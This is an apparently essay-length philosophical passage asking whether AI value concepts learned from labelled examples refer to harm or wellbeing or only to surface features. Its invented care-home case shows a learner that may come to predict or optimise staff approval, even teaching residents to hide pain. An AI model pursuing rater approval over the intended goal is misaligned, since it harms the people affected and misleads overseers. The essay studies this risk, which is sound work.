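# Do learned value concepts refer to something beyond their training examples?

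## What does it mean for a learned value concept to refer?

Reference is the relation between a word or mental representation and the thing or property it is about. "Mount Kilimanjaro" refers to a mountain, and "water" refers to a liquid. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about how reference comes about. The question matters for AI because developers now often try to give AI systems human values through data, instruction or interaction instead of explicit rules, an approach known as value learning. A system that learns "harm" or "fairness" this way forms a concept that it uses to sort cases, and one can ask what that concept refers to.

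Suppose a company trains a system on 50,000 short case descriptions that people have labelled "harm" or "no harm". The cases include beatings, thefts, botched operations and cruel jokes, and in nearly every "harm" case somebody ends up in distress. The company then gives the system a case unlike any of these, in which a carer slowly talks an elderly man out of seeing his friends and takes over all his decisions. The man stays cheerful throughout, and the system labels the case "no harm".

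Most people would call that answer wrong, but two different errors could have produced it. The system may have a concept of harm and have misjudged a hard case, as a doctor who knows what cancer is can misread a scan. Or it may have learned a concept of distress instead of harm, and applied that concept correctly.

A value concept is a representation a system uses to sort things as good, harmful, fair, healthy and the like. Its extension is all the cases to which it correctly applies, including cases nobody has encountered. Distress, in the example, is a surface feature, meaning a property that coincides with the intended one in training but may not elsewhere. The two stopped coinciding under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it later encounters.

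Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, illustrated extension with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ has the other, the two phrases have the same extension but differ in meaning. "Harm" and "distress" differ in extension too, because they nearly coincide in the training cases but not outside them. This is true even if no label ever shows the difference. Any finite set of examples fits more than one concept, so the labels alone cannot determine which one the system learned. Putnam also warned that treating an extension as a set with sharp edges is a severe idealisation. Even his example, "tree", has borderline cases, and "harm" surely has more.

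We therefore need a metasemantics, a theory of what makes a word or representation refer to one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) separates this from semantics, which pairs each expression with its meaning. "The word 'harm' refers to harm" is a true semantic claim, but it doesn't help with the carer. For that, we need to know what would make this system's concept refer to harm.

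### Reference through description

Descriptivism is the view that a term refers to whatever best fits the description or role its user associates with it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave the classical version, for proper names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version requires a speaker who uses a name for an object to think of the bearer as the only thing of a certain sort, and the object must in fact be the only thing of that sort. You might think of David Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, while Samantha Cameron might think of him as "my husband", and both descriptions pick out the same man. On this view, a speaker who has no description precise enough to single out one person does not refer to anyone.

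The view is appealing partly because it fits how people clarify whom they mean by a name. If you know two people called Boris and a friend mentions one of them, you ask which, and the friend answers with a description such as "the former prime minister". The view also explains how people can discover that two names refer to the same thing. Astronomers had to discover that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. This makes sense if each name abbreviates a different description, but there would have been nothing to discover if both simply meant the planet Venus. Even Kripke, whose lectures *Naming and Necessity* did most to discredit the theory, admitted that it had taken time "to get free of its seductive power".

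Tying a name to a single description causes problems, though. Frege himself noticed that people attach different descriptions to "Aristotle". And if the name just meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be true by definition, when in fact historians could discover that it is false. The usual remedy is the cluster view, on which a name refers to whatever satisfies enough of the associated descriptions, or a weighted majority of them. Aristotle could then turn out not to have been born in Stagira and still be the bearer of the name. Philosophers generally credit this view to John Searle's 1958 paper "Proper Names", but Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, argues that they have misread it, and that Searle treated the descriptions as presuppositions behind the use of a name. Whether or not Searle held it, the cluster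 view suits AI better than the single-description view, because whatever a system associates with "harm" after training will be a large and partly mistaken collection.

Kripke distinguished the descriptivist thesis that a description gives the meaning of a name from the weaker thesis that it only determines which object the name refers to. The weaker thesis is the relevant one for a learned concept, because the question is which cases the system's representation covers, whether or not it is synonymous with an English phrase.

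### Gödel and Schmidt

Kripke's best-known counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people have heard only one thing about Gödel, that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually made the discovery, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and has been credited with the work ever since.

In this story, Schmidt is the only person who fits the description "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". So if descriptivism is right, people whose only belief about Gödel is that he discovered this have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke answers that they have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

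The story is invented, but the lectures also give a similar real case. Many people "know" that Giuseppe Peano discovered the axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano's own footnotes credit Dedekind. Even so, people who say "Peano" are not referring to Dedekind. Other speakers have too little information to describe the person uniquely. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" can still ask who Feynman was.

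A descriptivist can instead use a more cautious description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem". Kripke replied that this is circular, because people must already be referring to Gödel to attribute a theorem to him. If every member of a community uses the name for whomever the others credit with the theorem, nothing determines whom the name refers to.

The Gödel case rests on a judgement about a story, and people may not all share it. Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued from a survey that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, points out that the case is only one of many empirical arguments in the lectures. That seems a fair reply as far as it goes. If the survey holds up, it removes the Gödel example and casts some doubt on the Peano case, which relies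 on the same sort of judgement. But it does not supply a description that singles out Feynman for someone who knows only that he was a physicist.

Kripke also conceded that a description can fix a name's reference, a point that later discussions tend to leave out. If you decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and stick to that, you do refer to Schmidt. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" in roughly this way. If the astronomer Leverrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he used the name for the planet responsible for certain disturbances in other planets' orbits. Kripke claimed that descriptions usually don't fix reference, because most people pick up the names they use from other people.

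### Chains of use

On the alternative view, a name refers to its bearer through a chain of communication that leads back to that bearer. If parents name their baby and talk about her to friends, and other people meet her, the name spreads. A speaker who later picks it up still refers to her, even if he has forgotten where he heard the name and knows almost nothing about her. In *Kripke’s theory of reference*, Sider says that a use of a name refers to an object if and only if it is the final member of a chain of uses whose adjacent members are properly linked, and whose first member is an initial baptism of that object with the name.

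Being "properly linked" requires more than a causal connection. Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your use is causally connected to the emperor, but you have started a new name. The speaker's beliefs about where the name came from don't matter. If you picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, you still refer to the orator even if you misremember getting the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

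Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, observes that a speaker can pass on command of a name merely by using it in someone's hearing, and that such transfers in principle always preserve reference. In practice, the reference sometimes changes. Kripke mentioned "Santa Claus", which may trace back to a historical saint to whom children no longer refer, and for reasons like this he called his proposal a better picture and not a theory. Gareth Evans raised a harder case with "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland but came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, responds that speakers typically ground a name in its bearer many times, through perceptual encounters long after the first naming. This gives the theory some room to explain how a name's reference can shift even though the original naming cannot change.

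The picture applies to kinds of thing as well as people. In *Kripke’s Wittgenstein and Kripke’s Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, Miller gives the example of someone who introduces "gold" as the word for the shiny, yellow, malleable metal in front of them. The word then refers to the element with atomic number 79, and later speakers inherit that reference even after everyone has forgotten the original description.

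### Twin Earth

Putnam's famous Twin Earth thought experiment is about general words of this sort. He imagined a distant planet almost exactly like Earth, including people who speak English. The liquid in its rivers and oceans tastes like water and quenches thirst like water, and its inhabitants call it "water", but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H2O. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analyzing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

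Putnam then set the case in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew what the liquid they called "water" was made of. He imagined an Earth speaker, Oscar1, and a Twin Earth counterpart, Oscar2, who were exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Oscar2 shared every belief Oscar1 had about "water". Yet Oscar1's word applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, as the word did on each planet in 1950. Their scientists would have taken about fifty years to discover the difference.

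Earlier theorists assumed both that knowing what a word means is purely a matter of the speaker's psychological state and that a word's meaning determines its extension. Putnam argued that nothing can satisfy both assumptions. If both held, two speakers in the same psychological state would have to use words with the same extension, but the two Oscars are in the same state and use a word with different extensions.

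Putnam argues that samples tie Oscar1's word to H2O. When somebody points to a glass and says "this is water", they mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that stuff is what others in the community have been calling "water". It may take any amount of science to determine whether two samples are the same liquid. The samples and the world fix what the word applies to, and speakers find out later what that is.

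What a word refers to can also depend on other people. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches, because some people in his community could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

Externalism is the general view that reference depends partly on facts outside the user's head, such as causal history, environment or community. Internalists hold that contents depend only on properties of the thinker's body, such as the brain. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now," though this is a remark rather than a survey result, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* still presents both views.

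Putnam thought that only some general words work like "water". "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Some diseases have turned out to have a common underlying cause, while others are only clusters of symptoms. Where there is no hidden structure, Putnam held that superficial characteristics determine what a word refers to. People who use a word may not know which kind it is. Philosophers dispute whether "harm" fits any of these patterns, and a later thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, is meant to show that moral words do not work like "water".

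### Referring to something while getting it wrong

For the system that misjudged the carer, the most important consequence of externalism is that a concept's user can refer to a thing and still be bad at recognising it. On this view, the user's own criteria do not fix what the concept refers to. In Putnam's example, a piece of metal passes every test for gold available in ancient Greece, but modern chemists can show that it is something else. Archimedes would have called it gold. Putnam holds that he would have been mistaken, because his Greek word already had the same extension as our "gold".

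You can resist this by saying that Archimedes used "gold" to mean whatever passed the tests of his day. Then he made no mistake, and we just use the word differently. Putnam replied that if we melted the odd piece in front of Archimedes, it might separate into two metals or otherwise behave unlike his other samples. Archimedes would eventually have concluded, by his own standards and without learning modern theory, that it might not be gold. This reply is persuasive about someone who cared whether the piece was really gold, but less so about someone who only wanted shiny yellow metal. It is an open question which of the two a trained system resembles.

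These examples mostly concern public words, whereas a learned value concept is primarily a state inside a system. But externalists have extended the argument to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes Tyler Burge's example of a woman with an ailment in her thigh who suspects that she has arthritis, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. Burge holds that her thought is still about arthritis, and is false, because her community's usage helps determine what she is thinking about.

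### Word, representation and motivating state

Even so, "what does the system's concept of harm refer to?" can be three questions at once, because "concept" could mean the word "harm" in the system's output, the internal representation it uses to sort cases, or the motivating state, which is the internal state that steers what the system does. The motivating state may differ from the representation behind the system's words.

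A con artist can understand honesty without being motivated by it. When he says "honest", the word refers to honesty, as it does for everybody else. His internal representation of honesty is probably excellent, since he needs to pick out trusting and truthful people quickly. But his goal is money, and even a thorough study of his vocabulary and his skill at telling honest people from liars would not reveal that he plans to steal people's savings.

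The harm-labelling system's word, internal representation and motivating state can also differ in what they pick out, and in more than one way. The system got the word "harm" from human speakers. If its use of the word counts as a proper link in the chain, which is far from obvious given the intention Kripke required, the word may refer to harm however poorly the system recognises cases. The internal representation came from training rather than being passed on by speakers, and it might cover harm or only distress. The motivating state could involve either of these or something else, such as whatever earns approval from the people who grade the answers.

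A system whose representation refers to harm can therefore still behave badly. It can overlook the harm the carer does, as Archimedes could mistake a false piece for gold, or it can recognise that harm but be steered by something other than avoiding it. Conversely, a system that has only a concept of distress, and acts to prevent distress, will behave well as long as harm and distress occur together, so good conduct on familiar cases is weak evidence about what its concept refers to.

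What a concept refers to affects what would count as a correction. If the system's concept refers to harm, then further facts about the elderly man, such as the friends he no longer sees and the choices he no longer makes, are evidence that its answer of "no harm" was mistaken. If the concept refers to distress, those facts are irrelevant, and the answer was right by the system's own standard because the man is cheerful.

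## Why do the examples alone not settle what is learned?

The company with the harm-labelling system might respond to the carer case by collecting another 50,000 examples. That would rule out some wrong concepts, perhaps including distress, but many other wrong concepts would still fit every label. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and their best-known examples involve a simple sum and the colour of emeralds.

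### Quus and grue

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus". Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that you have always used "plus" for another function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

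Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Your past sums fit addition, but they fit Kripke's function "quus" equally well. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If you meant quus by "plus" all along, the answer to 68 + 57 that matches your past usage is 5.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic also allows you perfect knowledge of everything you have done and thought, and asks which of those facts makes "plus" stand for addition. You could answer that you learned a general method, such as pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic replies, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* also describes, that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which matches counting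 only for the heaps you have dealt with so far. The sceptic can make the same reply to any further rule you cite to explain "count".

Nelson Goodman had earlier posed a similar puzzle about evidence. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) defines an object as grue if someone observes it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, even though the second implies that any emerald first seen after that time will be blue.

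Goodman's puzzle is about what to expect next, and Kripke's is about what a word already means. Both apply to a trained system, because you can ask how it will label a new case and which label would be correct given the concept it has.

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Aaronson, Lee and Li turn grue into a machine-learning problem. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photos in which the top-left pixel is always red. It could learn the intended rule, or one that gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. A network can represent both rules about equally easily, and both fit every photo, so the photos don't rule out the second one, even though nobody seriously expects a real network to start calling cats dogs because of one yellow pixel.

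### One sample, many kinds

A sample belongs to many kinds at once, so pointing at it does not settle which kind a word names. Someone who points at a gold brick and says "gold!" is pointing at a metal, a yellow thing and a block. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it is unclear whether the speaker names the sample as a metal, as a colour or as a shape. Wittgenstein raised it in 1929 when he asked whether calling a chair "Jacob" would really have named the chair or its shape. It is a problem for externalism, which seems to remove the need for a rule in the speaker's head. Putnam held that samples tie "gold" to a metal, and on this view the metal's nature determines what the word covers.

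Penelope Maddy proposed that perception settles what the word "gold" covers. Gold bracelets and gold triangles cause a certain brain state in the person who introduces the word, and yellow flowers do not. Maddy acknowledged that this isn't enough, since fool's gold can cause the same state and a tiny or distant piece of gold may fail to. She answered that nature determines which things belong to the same kind as the sample. Miller replies that this confuses two claims. Nature may determine whether a lump on Neptune is the same metal as the sample, but that doesn't make "gold" the name of the metal.

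A labelled example has the same problem. A photo of a care-home resident chatting by a window is an example of wellbeing, but also of calm, sociability, daylight and scenes that staff approve of. Some philosophers think that certain properties are reference magnets, which are easier to refer to because they mark more natural divisions of the world. If wellbeing were one of them, this would help the label refer to wellbeing rather than to the other properties in the photo.

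### "Magical Categories"

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), applied this kind of argument to a plan for giving machines values. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learn as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would easily tell a smiley face from a person, and complained in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky cared more about drama than truth.

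Yudkowsky replied that telling a smile from a molecular smiley face is trivial, because any program can detect that two images differ. The difficulty is deciding how to classify a new image. Suppose the training set has three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a car and a boat as negative ones. These examples fit both a concept that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them. How the machine generalises determines which concept it learns, and whether that concept is right depends on what people wanted.

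A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. Each way is a candidate for the concept being learned, and each labeled image only halves the number of candidates that remain.

Testing on held-out examples doesn't fix this if they have the same flaw as the training examples. Yudkowsky retells a story, which may never have happened, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 100 photos, and it classified another 100 perfectly, but in the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the photos with tanks on cloudy days and all the photos without them on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

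The essay also makes an argument specific to values. Suppose you show a machine living and dead people from ancient Greece and then ask it whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter to this case never affected any of the labels. The examples fit too many candidate concepts, and the people who labelled them may also not yet have worked out where their own concept ends.

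Critics of the essay point out that today's language models readily say that molecular smiley faces are not what people want. They conclude that counting possible concepts is a poor guide to what a network will learn. This is a fair criticism of the essay's pessimism, but the labels still don't determine the concept, since something else must have steered the models to the better answer. A correct answer is evidence about a model's words and representations, which may differ from what motivates it. Yudkowsky made the related point that a machine that had learned exactly which expressions count as smiles, and pursued them, could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

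### What the staff would tick

People who work on value learning have noticed that "things humans label as good" is a rival concept that is harder to dismiss than grue. We label examples in the hope that the system will learn what is good, but the rival concept fits the data at least as well, because the best explanation of the labels is that humans chose them.

In an invented example, staff at a care home label 1,000 scenes "resident is well" or "not well". In 20 of the scenes, the resident is hiding pain, and the staff miss it and tick "well". They label the other 980 correctly. The rule "the resident is well" fits 980 labels, while "what staff would tick" fits all 1,000, so a learner choosing by fit would favour the second rule.

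Suppose the learner assumes that, if the labels track wellbeing, each one has a 2% chance of being wrong. The logarithm of the probability of these labels is then

980 ln 0.98 + 20 ln 0.02 ≈ −19.8 − 78.2 ≈ −98 nats,

or about −141 bits, where each bit is a factor of two. "What staff would tick" predicts every label with certainty, so its log-likelihood is 0. By Bayes' rule, the learner's final odds are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these likelihoods. "The resident is well" therefore wins only if the learner favoured it in advance by more than 141 bits, which is odds of about 4 × 10^42 to 1.

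The result changes little if the staff rule is fallible. If it also has a 2% chance of error on each scene, the gap is still 20 ln 49, about 78 nats or 112 bits. More data of the same kind widens the gap. With 10,000 scenes, 200 misses and an infallible staff rule, it grows to about 1,400 bits.

The misses matter so much because they follow a pattern. If the 20 misses among 1,000 scenes were random, listing them would take about 138 bits, and a learner would gain almost nothing by memorising them. But one short description, "staff overlook pain that residents hide", covers all 20. A more capable learner is more likely to find that description, and so more likely to learn to predict the staff's ticks.

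A learner that predicts which scenes staff will tick might still have a concept of wellbeing, since it could first work out how the resident is doing and then correct for what staff tend to miss. But training on the labels rewards only accurate prediction, which doesn't require the system to value wellbeing itself. If its goal were to produce scenes that staff would tick, teaching residents to hide their pain would work as well as relieving it.

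### Inductive bias

Learners do generalise, so something must lead them to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. This is called inductive bias. In the care-home calculation it is the prior. In a neural network this bias comes from the architecture, the training algorithm and whatever the network learned before it saw the new examples.

A learner with no such preference would learn nothing about cases outside its examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland show this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. If you know only that a function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, about 288 quintillion functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 numbers to which 0 could be sent. If you began by treating all functions as equally likely, each of those numbers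 still has a probability of 1 in 19.

More than one function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. You would probably guess the one that sends every number to itself, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to argue that experience and evolution can strengthen an existing bias toward some guesses but can't create one. In the model, each creature in a vast population is born with a different function and survives a day only if its function returns that day's number unchanged. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if the population began as an even mix of all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance on the next new number.

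### Does simplicity favour the intended concept?

People usually reply that sensible learners prefer simple hypotheses. "Green" is simpler than "grue", whose definition includes a date, and "well" may seem simpler than "what these particular staff would tick".

Goodman replied that simplicity depends on which words you start with. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until the date, green afterwards) would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue until the date and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we favour "green" because it is entrenched in our practices. Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), adds that noticing green things was useful to our ancestors. Neither explanation gives us reason to expect a machine to favour "green" too.

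Goodman's response has a mathematical version. For any prior, one can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses the prior favours, so every bias is a bias towards simplicity in some language. John Norton makes a compatible point about science in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for the background facts that justify an inductive inference.

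Aaronson and colleagues make a more definite proposal, which is to prefer sparse rules, meaning rules that depend on few features. They assume that a learner perceives the world through distinct features. Their preference favors "green" over "grue" because "green" doesn't depend on the time. They prove that if the true rule uses at most k of n features, roughly (d + k log n)/ε examples are enough, where d measures how flexible the allowed rules are. With high probability, every rule that uses at most k features and fits those examples will have an error rate of at most ε. This holds even for new cases that differ greatly from the training cases, as long as the features used by either the true rule or the learned rule are distributed as before.

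Another test of the idea used census data. Models were trained on Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested on Texans. Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 87% when the model used around 100 of the 711 columns of data. It fell to 77% when the model used about 700, although accuracy on other Californians stayed near 88%. So a preference for sparse rules can help considerably when conditions change.

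The theorem is less reassuring for value concepts. "The resident looks cheerful" uses fewer features than "the resident is well", so a preference for sparse rules could favour the wrong one. The guarantee also fails when it matters most, which is when a system acts on its rule. Making residents look cheerful changes the distribution of cheerful looks, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. Goodman could also ask why these features count as the basic ones. Aaronson and colleagues extend their result to rules that depend on a few directions in the space of features, so it no longer depends on a particular choice of axes. But redefining the features the way "grue" redefines colour is a more drastic change than rotating axes.

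A better reply is that the learner has prior knowledge. Before it sees the 1,000 scenes, a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about pain, illness and old age. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that learners should favour what is accessible given the information they already have. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart needs only a few words to identify the whole text, while someone who has never come across it needs the text itself. Likewise, a learner that already has a concept of wellbeing can identify it from little further information, and I expect this explains most of the success of current models on cases like the smiley faces.

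But the same reading also teaches a model how busy care workers behave and what they miss, so "what staff would tick" also takes few bits to specify. It is hard to see where a 141-bit advantage for "the resident is well" would come from. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that an idealised learner based on accessibility can do worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival has information about the data built in. Their result is about predicting the data, which here are the staff's ticks, so better prediction leads the learner towards reproducing the staff's oversights.

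Developers can change the data, for example by having a doctor examine some residents, or tell the system that the labels contain mistakes. Two further questions are whether some boundaries fit the structure of the world better than others, as work on natural latents suggests, and how often trained systems learn surface features, which experiments on goal misgeneralization investigate.

### Does inductive bias answer the sceptic?

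Suppose developers found a learner whose bias led it to label all 20 hidden-pain scenes, and every similar scene they tried, "not well". They could then predict its behaviour with some confidence, but Kripke's sceptic would say they still hadn't found a fact that makes its concept refer to wellbeing.

Part of the reason is Kripke's point that simplicity helps us guess what the facts are, so it cannot itself be the fact that makes "plus" mean addition. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout on his book, summarises this point with the example of electrons. We use simplicity to choose between theories about electrons because we can't observe them directly, but a being that could observe them wouldn't need it.

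This doesn't quite cover a machine, because a machine's bias helps cause its responses as well as guiding us to what it has learned. That makes the bias a disposition, a tendency to give certain answers in certain conditions, and Kripke's sceptic has separate objections to dispositions. A person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to add in a lifetime, so they fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who reliably answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6". If the speaker means whatever function the answers follow, these answers are not errors, because they are correct for some function other than addition.

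The care-home staff are in the same position. They reliably tick "well" when a resident hides pain. If their ticks determine what they mean by "well", they made no mistakes, and "what staff would tick" is the right concept. Calling the 20 labels mistakes assumes that the staff's word refers to something beyond their own responses. A learner's inductive bias can affect whether it reproduces their ticks, but it doesn't determine whether the ticks or the learner's departures from them are errors.

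In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the sceptic's argument to language models and add experiments. In one, they gave models a step-by-step rule for addition. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the stated steps correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 of 100 right. These results are good evidence that correct answers don't reveal which procedure produced them, but weak evidence that the model means something other than addition, since people also make mistakes with 35-digit sums and the models in the study are far from the strongest available.

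I think inductive bias explains and predicts what a learner does but does not answer the sceptic. Some philosophers disagree and argue that the right dispositions, under suitable conditions, do constitute meaning. It is hard to specify those conditions without assuming what the speaker means. The sceptic's argument applies to people as much as to machines, so if it succeeds, the staff's word "well" has no determinate reference that a machine could fail to learn. Kripke himself called that conclusion "insane and intolerable". For a developer, the more pressing problem is that a machine's biases may differ from ours, which matters even if the sceptic is wrong.

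Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. We say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. Barman and colleagues point out that speakers live within this continuing practice of correction, whereas a model under test faces only a fixed record of past judgements. The care home could bring its system into such a practice by having a doctor examine the 20 residents, after which the staff would withdraw their ticks and the system would learn from the new labels. "What staff would tick after a doctor's examination" would then fit every label again, although the scenes where it differs from "the resident is well" should be rarer.

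## What would the concept refer to if descriptions fix reference?

The care-home staff's 20 ticks can be mistakes only if something besides the ticks determines what "well" refers to. Descriptivists say that the many beliefs the staff associate with "well" form a description, and that the word refers to whatever property fits it best. A resident in hidden pain may lack that property even though the staff ticked the box.

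A descriptivist has to state the description without relying on other value words. "Harm is whatever makes people worse off" is little help if nobody has said what "worse off" refers to.

### The Ramsey–Lewis method

The philosopher David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, showed how to define a whole group of words at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2024 revision) illustrates the method with one word, "water". You first collect platitudes, statements that nearly everyone who uses the word accepts, such as "water falls from the sky as rain". You then replace "water" with a variable, which gives "X falls from the sky as rain". Together, the resulting sentences describe a role, and "water" refers to whatever fills it, which chemists discovered is H2O.

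Value words need several variables, because the platitudes about harm also mention wellbeing and wrongness. Here are four of them, with h, b and w standing in for being harmful, wellbeing and being wrong:

| Platitude | With variables |
|---|---|
| Beatings, robberies and poisonings are usually harmful. | Beatings, robberies and poisonings usually have h. |
| Harmful acts lower somebody's wellbeing. | Acts with h lower somebody's b. |
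| Harmful acts are usually wrong. | Acts with h usually have w. |
| People who believe an act is wrong tend to avoid it. | People who believe an act has w tend to avoid it. |

Let T(h, b, w) be the four sentences on the right joined together. The Ramsey sentence states that some properties fill all three places:

∃h ∃b ∃w T(h, b, w)

The definition of harm then follows:

An act y is harmful if and only if ∃h ∃b ∃w [y has h and T(h, b, w)].

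An act is harmful if it has the property that fills the h place. This definition contains no value words, so someone with no moral concepts could understand it.

These four platitudes don't separate harm from distress. Suppose h is causing distress, b is comfort and w is being an act that most people condemn. All four platitudes are still true, because beatings usually cause distress, distressing acts lower somebody's comfort, most people condemn such acts, and people tend to avoid what they believe others condemn. The 2018 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* adds a clause requiring that exactly one set of properties fill the places. If these were the only platitudes, "harmful" would then refer to nothing. Without the clause, an act would count as harmful if it had any property that can fill the h place.

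The remedy is to add platitudes. One candidate is "an act can be harmful to someone who never feels any worse for it". Causing distress doesn't fit that platitude, but setting back a person's interests does. The carer who cut a cheerful old man off from his friends set back his interests, so if that property fits the platitudes best, the carer did harm.

It is hard to say how many platitudes are enough. Williamson (2001) warns in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* that if a moral theory is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, several sets of properties may satisfy it. But if the list of platitudes is long, some will be false and nothing will fit them all. Descriptivists therefore accept a near fit. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow say that a term refers to the "best deserver" of its role, provided that candidate fills the role well enough.

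### Moral functionalism

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, defend the best-known application of this method to ethics. They hold that "right" refers to the property that plays the rightness role in folk morality, the network of moral opinions and habits of reasoning that ordinary people share. Folk morality's input clauses, such as the platitude about beatings, lead from ordinary descriptions to moral verdicts. Its internal role clauses connect moral terms with one another, and its output clauses connect moral beliefs with what people do.

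Jackson and Pettit's main argument comes from the way people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, which tells us to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, object that it would sometimes have us punish the innocent, that it always demands the best act, however onerous, and that nobody could live by it. The first objection concerns input clauses, the second internal role clauses, and the third output clauses. If utilitarians answered all three, Jackson and Pettit say, it would be "game over", because utilitarians would have shown that their theory makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

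An externalist can accept this account of the debate and still reject the explanation. People also test theories about gold against their firmest beliefs about gold, but it doesn't follow that those beliefs determine what "gold" refers to.

Moral functionalism doesn't require the property that fills a role to be simple. Jackson compares the case to baldness. A huge number of hair distributions count as bald, and nobody can write them all down, yet people usually have no trouble telling who is bald. Harm might be similar, and if so, the lack of a simple formula for it would be no reason to think a network had failed to learn it.

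A more serious difficulty is deciding whose folk morality to use, since people disagree and many hold inconsistent views. Jackson proposes using "mature folk morality", which is what folk morality would become after enough debate and critical reflection. Stephen Yablo objected that "mature" looks like a value word itself. If it means "whatever people end up believing", people may end up believing something terrible, but if it means "the result of good reflection", the definition is circular. Jackson and Pettit also concede that people might never converge. There could be several mature theories, and speakers who followed different ones would sometimes use "right" for different properties.

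If beliefs about harm give "harm" its meaning, a system that revises those beliefs as it learns might end up with a different concept instead of a better understanding of harm. Jackson and Pettit partly answer this worry by remarking that two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous, provided they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. But that distinction is hard to apply to a network, because training adjusts the same weights whether the lesson is about what harm is or about which acts cause it.

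### Decision rules and roles

A trained network doesn't contain a list of platitudes, so a descriptivist has to say what counts as its description. One candidate is its decision rule. Suppose the harm-labelling system gives each case x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and outputs "harm" if the score is above 0.5. If the description is "whatever scores above 0.5", the concept's extension is

{x : s(x) > 0.5}

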